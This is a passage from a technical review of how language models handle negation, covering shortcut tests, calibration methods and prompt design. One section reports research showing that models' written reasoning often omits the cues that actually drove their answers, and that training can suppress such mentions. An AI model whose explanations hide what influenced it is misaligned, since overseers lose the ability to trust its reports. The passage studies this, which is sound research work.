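Here attention lowered the probability of the forbidden word, and the feed-forward component raised it. In the base version of Qwen2.5, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy by switching off attention in the last few layers. Instruction training may explain the difference, or late attention may be more useful when the prompt contains an explicit prohibition. The measured effects of attention are small, though. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the word's probability by at most 10 percentage points.

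Rana also shows why a study of failures needs successes for comparison. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so this pattern doesn't by itself explain the failures.

Findings also differ on which layers matter for prohibitions. Mann and colleagues switched off individual attention heads and found that those promoting a forbidden word most strongly were concentrated in layers 12 to 17. In Rana's experiment, successes and failures diverged only in the last six of 28 layers.

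### Other models and other forms of negation

Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues studied explicit negation words and answers of one or a few words. Negation can also take the form of a prefix or a verb such as "fail". In *DECODING LOGICAL NEGATION IN LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues looked for a representation that covers these forms in Gemma-2-27B, a larger model. They used made-up words so that the model couldn't rely on familiar associations. A small set of features in layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing these features could reverse how the model treated a statement. This suggests that a model can represent negation in general. But those associations are the main influence that competes with "not", so an experiment without them doesn't show how often negation would determine the answer to ordinary questions.

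Results from very small models can depend heavily on the prompts. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) identified attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small that affect how it responds to negation. Switching them off raised the study's negation score on the researchers' own sentences but slightly lowered it on an outside dataset. The score is hard to interpret. It is positive when negation makes a word less probable, which the researchers count as a failure, but that would be the correct response for a word like "fly" after "Birds cannot".

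Zhou and colleagues used prompts with no solved examples, which is the largest gap in applying their findings to few-shot prompting. Attention heads in the later layers also copy labels from prompt examples, sometimes overriding a correct answer. These could be the same heads that promote "frog" after "not an amphibian", or different heads whose effects add up. Repeating the attention-sink experiment with and without prompt examples would help show which.

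## How to test whether a prompt or model relies on a shortcut

Most people who write prompts can't look inside the model, but they can change the prompt or the query and see how the answers change. The table lists six ways to do this, ordered roughly from the least work to the most.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the query with empty text such as "N/A" | A pull towards one label from the prompt | Shortcuts that depend on words in the query |
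| Swap the label words or the order of the options | A preference for a word, letter or position | Reliance on "not" or on word association |
| Repeat the test with new random examples | Results that depend on one set of examples | Cues that most sets share |
| Add "not" and change nothing else (minimal pairs) | Answers that ignore "not" | Answers that treat "not" as a sign for No, if No is always correct after "not" |
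| Use all four combinations of cue and label | Reliance on a suspected cue | Cues that nobody suspected |
| Have people rewrite natural passages (contrast sets) | Failures across many forms of negation | Which cue caused a failure |

The first test, which uses "N/A" as an empty query, can mislead when the prompt examples link "not" with a label. A model that has learned to answer Yes when "not" is absent will lean towards Yes on "N/A", which looks like a general bias towards that label. A second empty query that includes "not" would help distinguish this shortcut from a general bias.

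Redrawing the examples in a prompt shows how much a result depends on one particular set, just as FormatSpread shows how much it depends on the layout. In *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) tested GPT-3 with five separately drawn sets of examples and averaged the results. Averaging doesn't remove a cue that runs through the whole dataset the examples come from, such as the link between "Nobody" and contradiction in SNLI.

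For minimal pairs, the tester can compare either the answers or the log-odds. Comparing log-odds can also reveal an effect of "not" that is too weak to change the answer. The result also depends on which pairs are counted. Yoon and colleagues left out the plain questions that a model got wrong. This separates failures of negation from ignorance, but it gives a higher rate than the share of all pairs with two correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60% of the counted cases, but it missed nearly half of the plain questions, so it can have got both versions right in at most about a third of all pairs.

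### A worked audit

Suppose a model has to answer Yes if a statement is true and No if it is false. Four statements about a beagle cover every combination of "not" and label:

- "A beagle is a dog" (Yes)
- "A beagle is not a pigeon" (Yes)
- "A beagle is a pigeon" (No)
- "A beagle is not a dog" (No)

The first and last statements form a proper minimal pair, but a model that says No whenever it sees "not" would get both right. Testing the other two as well exposes this shortcut.

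Now suppose a prompt contains only examples of the first and last kinds, so that "not" always goes with No. The tester follows them with 200 queries, 50 of each kind, each about a different subject. The first column of results is invented, and the others show what three simple rules would score.

| Query | Model | Ignore "not" | Say No if "not" appears | Always say Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, without "not" | 48 of 50 (96%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
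| Yes, with "not" | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No, without "not" | 22 of 50 (44%) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| No, with "not" | 47 of 50 (94%) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Overall | 68.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The three rules can be distinguished by the scores in each row, but not by the overall scores. The model's accuracy is 95% (95 of 100) in the first and last rows, where the cue and the label agree, and 42% (42 of 100) in the middle two, where they disagree, a gap of 53 points.

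The standard error of this gap is:

√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.054

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points either way, so the gap is probably between 42 and 64 points.

The same table shows that accuracy was 70% without "not" and 67% with it, so there is little sign that the model ignores the word. Accuracy was 68% when the answer was Yes and 69% when it was No, so there is little sign of a general label bias either. The model answered No 101 times out of 200, and a tester who only counted the labels would have found nothing wrong. Its answers still depended on whether the statements were true, since it answered No to 69% of the false statements and only 32% of the true ones.

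### Is it the prompt or the model?

A gap of 53 points could come from the prompt examples, from a tendency the model learned in training, or from both. To separate these causes, the tester reruns the same queries with a balanced prompt, which contains equal numbers of all four kinds of example. Suppose accuracy is then 92% on queries where "not" and the label are paired as they were in the first prompt, and 78% on the others. The gap has shrunk to 14 points, so the skewed examples account for the other 39. If we treat the two runs as independent, the margin of error on that 39-point difference is about ±14 points.

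These margins account only for the choice of queries. Another set of skewed examples might have produced a larger or smaller gap, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several prompts of each kind. The balanced prompt may also understate the model's tendency to use the shortcut, because half of its examples contradict the shortcut. A run without examples would measure that tendency more directly.

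Comparing misleading examples with ordinary ones, or with none, can change the conclusion. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested models that read both images and text, using cues such as the order of the options or asterisks around one answer. The models saw no examples, 25 ordinary ones, or 25 in which the cue always marked the right answer. The misleading examples significantly widened the accuracy gap only in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The other models often had large gaps already, so testing them only with the misleading prompt might have suggested that the examples caused the gap.

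When each question appears in two versions, one with the cue on the right answer and one with it on a wrong answer, Balasubramanian and colleagues use McNemar's test:

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of questions the model gets right only when the cue helps, and b is the number it gets right only when the cue misleads. With invented counts of a = 40 and b = 5, the result is 35²/45 = 27.2, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. Questions the model gets right in both versions or wrong in both don't affect the result.

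Models that sample their answers can also switch by chance. Imran and colleagues therefore report switches towards the option the cue favours separately from switches away from it. If the cue has no effect, the two counts should be about equal.

### Contrast sets and consistency

Templates like the beagle statements are easy to control but unlike most real text. A contrast set starts with a natural example and adds versions that people have edited slightly, often so that the correct answer changes. CondaQA applies this to negation. Crowd workers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation, wrote questions about what it implied, and edited each passage in three ways:

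- A paraphrase keeps the meaning, for example by changing "uncommon" to "rare".
- A scope edit changes what the negation applies to. In one passage, a ban covered both the sale and the transport of alcohol, and the edited version allowed transport.
- An affirmative edit removes the negation and reverses the statement.

The scope edits changed the answers to 70.6% of the questions, and the affirmative edits changed 77.7%. Contrast sets take a lot of work to build. This one has 14,182 questions and took 36 workers about seven months.

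A group consists of one question with all four versions of its passage. Consistency is the share of groups in which the model answers the question correctly for all four versions.

| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering No | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| Model trained on the questions without the passages | 52.3% | 11.8% |
| The same, but also told the negation word | 56.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3 with prompt examples | 52.4% | 5.2% |
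| InstructGPT with prompt examples | 60.9% | 20.3% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, fine-tuned on CondaQA | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |

GPT-3 seems about as accurate as a model that never saw the passages. But it is less than half as consistent, so its correct answers are poor evidence that it understood the negations.

Consistency cannot exceed accuracy, because a group counts only if all four of its answers are correct. It can be much lower, since one wrong answer disqualifies the whole group. For an accuracy of p, consistency lies between max(0, 4p − 3) and p. At 73% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0% to 73%, while at 92% accuracy it must be at least 68%.

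*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) proposes comparing a model's consistency with what it would be if the same number of correct answers were scattered at random. For pairs of questions with opposite answers, consistency is the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy and 25% consistency, but a model that ignores the difference between the questions and gives the same answer to both gets 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. Consistency below the random level can be a sign of a shortcut.

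Johnson and Marasović applied this to CondaQA pairs made of an original passage and its scope edit. The large version of UnifiedQA-v2 had an accuracy of 66.8% and a consistency of 42.9%, slightly below the roughly 45% expected if errors were scattered at random. The 3B version had an accuracy of 74.2% and a consistency of 56.1%, slightly above the expected 55%. These small differences don't prove that either model was free of shortcuts. The expected values assume that all questions are equally hard, but two questions about the same passage are often both easy or both hard, which raises consistency and may hide the effect of a shortcut.

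### Newer consistency scores

Tan and Blanco tested small models on CondaQA in 2026, and none reached the 42% that the best model scored in 2022. Their highest score was 33.4%, from a version of RoBERTa with extra training on negation. Llama-3.2-3B scored 14.8% without examples. These models have at most 3 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reports results for larger models on a different test, which has 350 families of five questions. Each family has a basic question and four rewritten versions, including one negated and one doubly negated. A family counts as consistent if the model answers all five questions correctly.

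| Model | Basic question | All five versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had answered every version as reliably as the basic one, and its errors had been independent, its consistency would have been about 95%. The rewritten versions must therefore have been harder for it. It answered both the basic question and the rewritten one correctly in 84.6% of families when the rewrite used double negation, and in 98.7% when the rewrite only put the question into the passive.

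Negation may not explain all of this difference. GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest, 72.4%, on versions that replace "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Concluding from the new wording that the ground is wet when it is raining requires a harder inference as well as handling two negations. Questions such as "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" are also hard for people to answer with a plain Yes or No.

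### Reporting results by condition

An average can stay the same while the results for particular types of question change a lot. When Gu and Chen set GPT-5.4 to a high level of reasoning, its overall consistency stayed at 86.6%. But its consistency rose from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations and fell from 92% to 20% on questions with words such as "all" and "some". This drop had little to do with negation. On the 250 questions of that type, the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, up from 5.

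Splitting CondaQA's questions by whether an edit changes the correct answer gives a more useful result. Ravichander and colleagues took questions that the fine-tuned 3B model had answered correctly for the original passage and checked its answers after the scope edit. The model got 91% right when the correct answer stayed the same but only 63% when it changed. A model that always repeated its original answers would score 100% and 0%, so this model did respond to the edits, though not reliably.

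To interpret such figures, a tester should work out in advance what a known shortcut would score in each condition, as with the simple rules compared on ScoNe. If a model's scores drop in the conditions where the shortcut's would, that is much stronger evidence of the shortcut than a low average, although another rule may predict the same scores.

### Can word importance reveal a shortcut?

Attribution methods estimate how much each word of the input contributed to an answer. Tang and colleagues used one called LIME, which hides words and measures how the model's performance changes. They applied it to the words in the prompt examples and found that the planted trigger, such as "water", strongly influenced the model's answers on test items that contained it. Unlike tests that cross cue and label, this method can therefore point to cues that nobody suspected.

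This method is less useful for "not". Hiding "not" in "A beagle is not a dog" should change the answer from No to Yes whether the model understands the negation or treats the word as a sign for No, so "not" would have high importance in both cases. "A beagle is not a pigeon" separates the two models, because hiding "not" should change the answer from Yes to No for the model that understands negation and from No to Yes for the one that uses the shortcut. The tester needs to know the direction of the change and the correct label, as in the audit.

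### Does written reasoning reveal the shortcut?

A model's explanation of its answer may not reveal that it relied on a shortcut. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used prompt examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it.

Chua and colleagues found much the same when they read 1,040 explanations for answers that followed a misleading cue. They found only two kinds of cue acknowledged: an answer the user had suggested and an argument the user had supplied. None of the explanations mentioned that the model had learned from the examples to judge a bet by its outcome.

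Outputs from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, mention cues more often than those from other models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reused the black-square test that had misled GPT-3.5 and looked only at cases where the model switched to the option marked in the query. Outputs from three reasoning models in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families cited the square as an influence in 17%, 25% and 35% of these cases. The highest rate among the other models was 3%.

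Even reasoning models did not explain most of their switches. Some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the square, since Chua and Evans found that between 1% and 5% of answers changed for unrelated reasons. But the cues they studied caused more switches than that, so chance is unlikely to account for most of the unexplained switches.

The always-A pattern is still harder to detect in a model's written reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and found that reasoning models rarely mentioned the pattern, although they were about as susceptible to such cues as other models. The researchers suggest that models more readily mention cues that seem a reasonable basis for an answer, such as a mark beside an option. Alternatively, the pattern may change the probability of A directly, without becoming a step in the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought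 Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that models acknowledged explicit cues more faithfully than implicit ones in all 22 of its comparisons.

The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint depends on which part of the output researchers check and how they count. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), words related to a misleading hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A tester who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions. Counting keywords is also crude, because a model may mention a hint in order to reject it. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared two automatic methods for judging whether models had acknowledged a hint, and they gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

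A model's reasoning can reveal a problem even when it doesn't mention the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues found explanations that supported the correct answer but abruptly ended with a different one. These reversals were more common when the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so they are a good reason to examine the prompt.

An explicit statement in a model's written reasoning that it followed a pattern is fairly good evidence of a shortcut, but the absence of such a statement is weak evidence against one. Imran and colleagues trained two models to give the same responses with and without a misleading cue. When the cue still changed an answer, the trained models mentioned it much less often than before. A tester can use the written reasoning to find cues worth testing, but needs to compare answers with and without each cue to learn whether it affects them.

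## Correcting label bias by calibration

If a test shows that a prompt pulls answers towards one label, its writer can leave the prompt alone and change how the scores become an answer. A model choosing between two labels normally gives the positive one whenever its log-odds are above zero. Calibration moves this threshold from zero to an estimate of the bias, c:

answer Positive if the log-odds of Positive over Negative > c

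Ideally, c equals the log-odds the model would give for a query with no evidence either way. Zhao and colleagues compare the procedure to zeroing a scale before use. In statistics, though, "calibration" usually means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right.

### A worked example

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced for GPT-3, estimates c by putting an empty query such as "N/A" after the prompt examples. After one Negative and one Positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, so the estimate of c is log(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48.

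Now suppose that an empty query gives Positive 0.8 and Negative 0.2, and a real review gives 0.7 and 0.3. The model leans towards Positive, but less than it does with no review at all. The calculation has two steps:

1. Divide each probability by its value for the empty query: 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.
2. Divide both results by their sum, 2.375, so that they add up to one: 0.37 and 0.63.

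The review's log-odds are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which is below the threshold c = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the answer changes from Positive to Negative.

Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities for three inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a hidden word and an empty string. On film reviews with one prompt example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 74.2% with "N/A" alone and 79.0% with all three. Using the word "the" instead gave 69.1%.

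### Other ways to estimate the threshold

Later methods keep the same decision rule but estimate c differently.

| Method | Estimate of c | Extra runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds for an empty query | One to three per prompt |
| Domain-context calibration | Log-odds for random words from the task's texts | About 20 per prompt |
| Batch calibration | Mean log-odds over a batch of real queries | None |
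| Pointwise mutual information scoring | Log-odds of the two options after a short generic text | One per option |

Domain-context calibration corrects a bias that "N/A" can't reveal. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J on detecting hate speech in tweets. Given random English words, the model favored neither "hate" nor "neutral". When the random words came from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, so the task's vocabulary was enough to produce the bias. The method averages the label probabilities over 20 strings of random words from the task's texts, each of typical length. With averages of 0.95 and 0.05, c is log(19), or 2.94, so the model has to give "hate" a probability above 0.95 before the answer becomes "hate".

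Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, use real queries instead, without needing to know their labels. For M queries:

c = (sum of the M log-odds) / M

If four reviews have log-odds of 2.5, 2.1, 0.9 and 0.5 for Positive, the uncalibrated model labels them all Positive. Calibration subtracts their mean, 1.5, so the first two stay Positive and the last two become Negative. In the study, about ten queries were enough for a good estimate of the mean.

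Pointwise mutual information (PMI) scoring measures how much more probable the question makes an option:

score of an option = log P(option | question) − log P(option | generic text)

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate the need for this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but the model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. For a prompt such as "The bar closed because", the generic text is "because". The options change with each question, so c changes too. The method was designed mainly for prompts without examples, where it corrects for how common an answer's wording is.

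PMI scoring doesn't always help. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

### The early results

Contextual calibration greatly improved GPT-3's accuracy on some tasks. On DBPedia, adding the first example to the prompt made the smaller GPT-3 model less accurate without calibration, but raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 61.6% with calibration. On RTE, a two-label inference task, calibration did not help the largest GPT-3 model when the prompt had eight examples. Its accuracy was 66.2% before calibration and 65.5% after.

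Fei and colleagues report that domain-context calibration improved average performance by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, on a measure that weights each label equally. The benefit was greatest where the task's vocabulary favoured one label. On three sets of tweets, domain-context calibration raised GPT-J's score from 50.8 to 64.2, whereas contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models, using one prompt example per label. These are the accuracies of the smaller model:

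| Task | Uncalibrated | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 68.5% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |

The larger model's average rose from 75.2% to 81.1% with batch calibration and to 77.8% with contextual calibration.

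The losses on MultiNLI and QNLI matter for negation because many negation tests also use pairs of sentences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that "N/A" isn't neutral in such a task. When it fills both places in the template, the two texts are identical, so the model may treat one as following from the other. The estimate of c is then too high, and the calibrated model predicts "entailment" too rarely.

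### Labels of more than one word

Contextual calibration can fail badly when labels have different lengths. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended it to whole labels by dividing each label's full probability by its probability after an empty query. Llama 3.1 8B's average score over eight datasets fell from 54.2 to 15.4. Short labels are much more probable than long ones after an empty query, so the division penalises them too heavily and the model chooses long labels almost regardless of the text.

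Their solution, normalised contextual calibration, first takes the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities. For a label of n tokens:

normalised probability = (probability of the whole label)^(1/n)

A two-token label with token probabilities of 0.04 and 0.9 has a full probability of 0.036 and a normalised probability of 0.19. The method then divides the normalised probability by the label's normalised probability for an empty query, which corrects for labels with a predictable ending. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose to 63.5, and across the models tested the method beat the next best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points.

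It did worse than uncalibrated scoring on AG News and SST-5, two tasks with only four or five labels, all of them shown in the prompt examples. For single-token answers such as A and B, the normalisation changes nothing, since n is 1.

### Label collapse in diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. Guo and Yuan tested three such models, each with 8 billion weights, alongside the Llama and Qwen models described earlier. They looked for label collapse, where a model gives nearly every query the same label.

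When the labels were "circle" and "square" and the prompt had eight examples in alternating order, all five models always answered "circle". With "positive" and "negative", two of the three diffusion models chose "positive" about 90% of the time, but the third, iLLaDA, chose it 50% of the time and did the task well. Collapse onto one label therefore seems to depend more on the label words and the model's training than on how the model generates text.

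Guo and Yuan then applied calibration to 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair, 26 of them from diffusion models.

| Method | Combinations returned to balance |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 16 of 45 |
| Domain-context calibration | 16 of 45 |
| A variant of PMI scoring | 4 of 45 |
| Batch calibration | 45 of 45 |

Subtracting an average leaves some queries on each side of zero even if the model has learned nothing about the task, so batch calibration's perfect result does not show that the model has learned it. Accuracy is a better measure, and it recovered in 36 of the 45 cases. In the other nine, the centred scores contained no information about the query, so a better threshold could not restore accuracy.

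Contextual calibration often failed because the empty query showed only part of the bias. Among the 38 most severe cases, it never worked when the log-odds for empty queries were less than 55% of the average for real ones. It could also stop working as the prompt grew. One diffusion model stayed close to balance with up to 16 examples but answered "positive" every time with 24.

With four labels instead of two, the difference was even larger. Contextual calibration repaired 49 of 894 collapsed cases and batch calibration 824.

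These results come from reading the label scores in a single pass. Guo and Yuan also added the contextual correction at every step while the diffusion models generated their answers. They count four successes among 96 conditions, though some of the 96 had no collapse to repair. Two of the four were partial successes, in which one label still made up about three-quarters of the answers.

### Identical labels and lopsided answers

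Liu prompted Pythia-1B with eight examples that all had the same label, then applied contextual calibration. Accuracy on the dog-and-cat task rose from 0% to 60%, and Liu treats the missing 40 points as an effect that calibration can't remove. This probably overstates the failure, because with balanced labels the model scored only 56% in Liu's main comparison and about 80% in another run. Identical labels may therefore account for between 0 and about 20 of the missing 40 points.

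The improvement is also hard to interpret because every query described a dog. Any large enough shift towards "dog" would raise the score, even in a model that couldn't tell the animals apart. The rise in accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task is hard to interpret for the same reason. On the negation task, the unchanged score shows that the estimated shift was too small to change any answer. It doesn't show whether the model understood the negation.

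Liu adds that PMI scoring can worsen the bias when the labels are nonsense words. Without the examples, a model gives "foo" almost no probability, and dividing by that small number raises its score even further.

In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked two open models whether excerpts from computer logs showed an anomaly. Half of the excerpts did. The researchers tested each model on four sets of logs with three kinds of prompt, making 24 combinations. A combination counted as lopsided if the model reported an anomaly in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the excerpts. There were 11 lopsided combinations without calibration, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration.

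Batch calibration's failure on a balanced set is surprising, but a few extreme scores could explain it. If nine queries have log-odds of 1 and a tenth has −9, the mean is zero, so subtracting it changes no answers and nine of the ten queries still get the same label.

### What a constant shift cannot repair

Calibration subtracts the same number from every query's log-odds, so it never changes how the queries rank. If one query should be labeled Positive and another Negative, calibration can make both answers correct only if the first query already has the higher log-odds.

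Suppose a model ignores "not" and assigns log-odds of −3.5 to "pigeon" over "dog" for both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___". A threshold c below −3.5 gives "pigeon" for both prompts and one above it gives "dog" for both, so no value of c can make the model answer the two prompts differently.

A constant shift can also fail when "not" has a strong effect. In this invented example, "not" moves the log-odds by 3 in the right direction for both animals:

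| Subject | Log-odds of "pigeon" over "dog", "is" | Log-odds, "is not" | Correct answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beagle | −3.5 | −0.5 | pigeon |
| A rock dove | +3.5 | +0.5 | dog |

The threshold c must be below −0.5 to get the negated beagle question right and above +0.5 to get the negated rock dove question right. No threshold meets both conditions, because the word association makes "dog" more likely for the beagle and "pigeon" more likely for the rock dove.

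An unbalanced test could hide this problem. If it contained only the two beagle questions, batch calibration would set c to their mean, −2, and the model would answer both correctly. But with the same threshold, the model would answer "pigeon" to both rock dove questions.

One could subtract the score of each plain question from the score of its negated version. This gives +3 for the beagle and −3 for the rock dove, so both negated answers are correct. But the tester has then supplied the rule that "not" reverses the answer, so the method would fail wherever a negation word is out of scope or otherwise irrelevant.

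Calibration can even strengthen the effect of a spurious cue, such as an association between "not" and the label No in the prompt examples. Suppose this cue adds 1 to the log-odds of Yes when "not" is absent and subtracts 1 when it is present. Because "N/A" does not contain "not", it gives a bias estimate of c = 1. Subtracting this estimate removes the bias for queries without "not" but doubles it, from −1 to −2, for queries with "not". Batch calibration on equal numbers of both kinds of query would find an average bias of zero and leave both biases unchanged. A separate threshold for each kind would remove them, but only if the tester already knew about the cue.

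Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* that models often rely on what they already associate with the prompt examples instead of learning how the inputs relate to the labels. Their method, In-Context Calibration, takes the examples into account when correcting the scores. They report substantial improvements for OPT, GPT and Llama 2 models, both with ordinary labels and with unrelated words as labels. These gains are weak evidence that the method would help with negation, because learning a new name for a category is a different task from reversing an answer after "not".

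### Practical limits

All these methods need the probability of each label, but many commercial models return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Patel and colleagues, for example, calibrated only models that they ran on their own hardware. A user can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times, but this is expensive. If a hundred answers are identical, the user can also conclude only that the other label is improbable, and cannot get a usable estimate of the log-odds.

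Batch calibration also treats an uneven set of answers as a sign of bias, when the correct labels may themselves be uneven. For example, a batch might contain nine positive reviews with log-odds spread evenly from 1 to 3, and one negative review with log-odds of −2. An uncalibrated model gets all ten right. Batch calibration subtracts the mean of 1.6, so the model labels the three weakest positive reviews as negative and accuracy falls to 70%.

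This may partly explain why the larger PaLM 2 model lost about 3 points on each of two paraphrase tasks with batch calibration, though the smaller model gained on both. A user with some labelled queries need not rely on the batch alone. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the estimated bias by the factor that gave the best accuracy on labelled data, which raised the smaller model's average from 74.3% to 75.3%.

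## Choosing examples and asking for reasoning

Changing the prompt, unlike calibration, might get a model to take account of "not". The writer can choose examples that contradict a shortcut, ask the model to reason before answering, or reword the question without negation.

### A balanced four-example prompt

As with the bets in Hindsight Neglect, the prompt needs some examples where the suspected cue does not match the label. For yes-or-no questions with "not", four examples cover every combination. Each example below asks whether a statement is true, because a question such as "Is copper not a metal?" can sound like a request for agreement. The last two columns show the answers that two shortcuts would produce.

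| Statement | Is it true? | Ignore "not" | Say No if "not" appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salmon is a fish. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copper is not a metal. | No | Yes | No |
| A violin is a vegetable. | No | No | Yes |
| Oslo is not a river. | Yes | No | No |

Each shortcut gets two of the four examples wrong, and so does always answering Yes. A rule that depends only on whether "not" appears and whether the statement would be true without it gives a Yes or No answer for each of four combinations, so there are 2^4 = 16 such rules. The prompt has one example of each combination, so the only such rule that fits all four examples is to judge the statement without "not" and reverse the answer if "not" appears.

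The examples also avoid some less obvious cues. All four statements have five words, and the two that begin with "A" have different labels. Recency bias could still favour Yes, the last label. The writer can offset this by reordering the examples for half the queries so that the labels run No, Yes, Yes, No.

Four examples are too few to rule out cues that nobody thought of. If an irrelevant feature appears in each example with a probability of one half, the chance that it predicts all four labels, directly or in reverse, is 2 × (1/2)^4 = 1/8. Among 40 such features, about five would predict all four labels. With eight examples, the chance for each feature falls to 1/128. Drawing new examples for each query also helps, because an accidental cue is unlikely to favour the same label every time.

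The prompt also leaves open some wrong rules about negation itself. The two rules in this table fit all four examples.

| Query | Correct answer | Reverse once if "not" appears | Reverse for each "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, which is not a gas, is a metal. | Yes | No | No |
| It is not true that copper is not a metal. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copper is never a metal. | No | Yes | Yes |

DeBERTa could not handle double negation because of a similar gap in its training data. To close such a gap in a prompt, the writer has to add examples of each kind with both labels. If the only example with "not" out of scope were the first copper sentence, "which is not" would become a cue for Yes. Adding "Copper, which is not a gas, is a vegetable", labeled No, would balance it.

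### Do contrasting examples work?

A model may keep using a shortcut even when some examples in the prompt contradict it. Such examples seemed to work in Chua and colleagues' test with bets, where GPT-3.5 made far fewer errors when half the examples contradicted the outcome rule. They worked much less well against a shortcut that ChatGPT had learned in training.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT on HANS, an inference dataset in which the premise and hypothesis always share many words. For example, "The judges supported the manager and the lawyers" does not entail "The lawyers supported the manager". The prompt examples also came from HANS and had balanced labels, so word overlap did not predict the label. ChatGPT was still more accurate when the answer was entailment, by 26 points without examples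 and by 16 to 27 points with them, depending on the experiment.

Changing the label words made more difference. The researchers replaced Yes and No with arbitrary symbols such as A4 and B6, which have no link to entailment in ordinary text.

| Prompt | Accuracy, 4 examples | Gap | Accuracy, 32 examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task described, labels Yes and No | 72.4% | 20.3 points | 72.7% | 26.7 points |
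| Task not described, symbols as labels | 52.8% | none | 68.9% | 2.0 points |
| Symbols as labels, task described in the first example only | 73.7% | none | 73.3% | 6.6 points |

A small gap isn't enough on its own. In the second row, the model had four examples and was close to guessing, which produces no gap. The study also recorded a gap only when it favoured entailment, so there may be a gap in the other direction where the table says "none". The third prompt's result is more convincing because accuracy stayed at the level of the first. Adding an instruction to consider the meaning and not focus on word overlap helped only a little more.

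Arbitrary labels might also weaken the association between "not" and the word "No". Sun and colleagues didn't test this, and their results come from a single model that is now old.

### Explanations attached to examples

A label doesn't tell the model why an answer is correct, but an explanation can. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight examples:

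- Examples with labels only.
- Examples with an explanation of the correct label.
- Examples with an explanation for every possible label, followed by the correct one. For an inference pair, the prompt gives a case for entailment, one for neutral and one for contradiction.

GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and each model had to write its own in the same format before answering. The table gives accuracy on *Not another Negation Benchmark*, the inference test that contains the sentence about not promising to help. The figures are averages over four draws of examples from SNLI.

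| Model | Labels only | Correct label explained | Every label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 78.3% | 78.8% |
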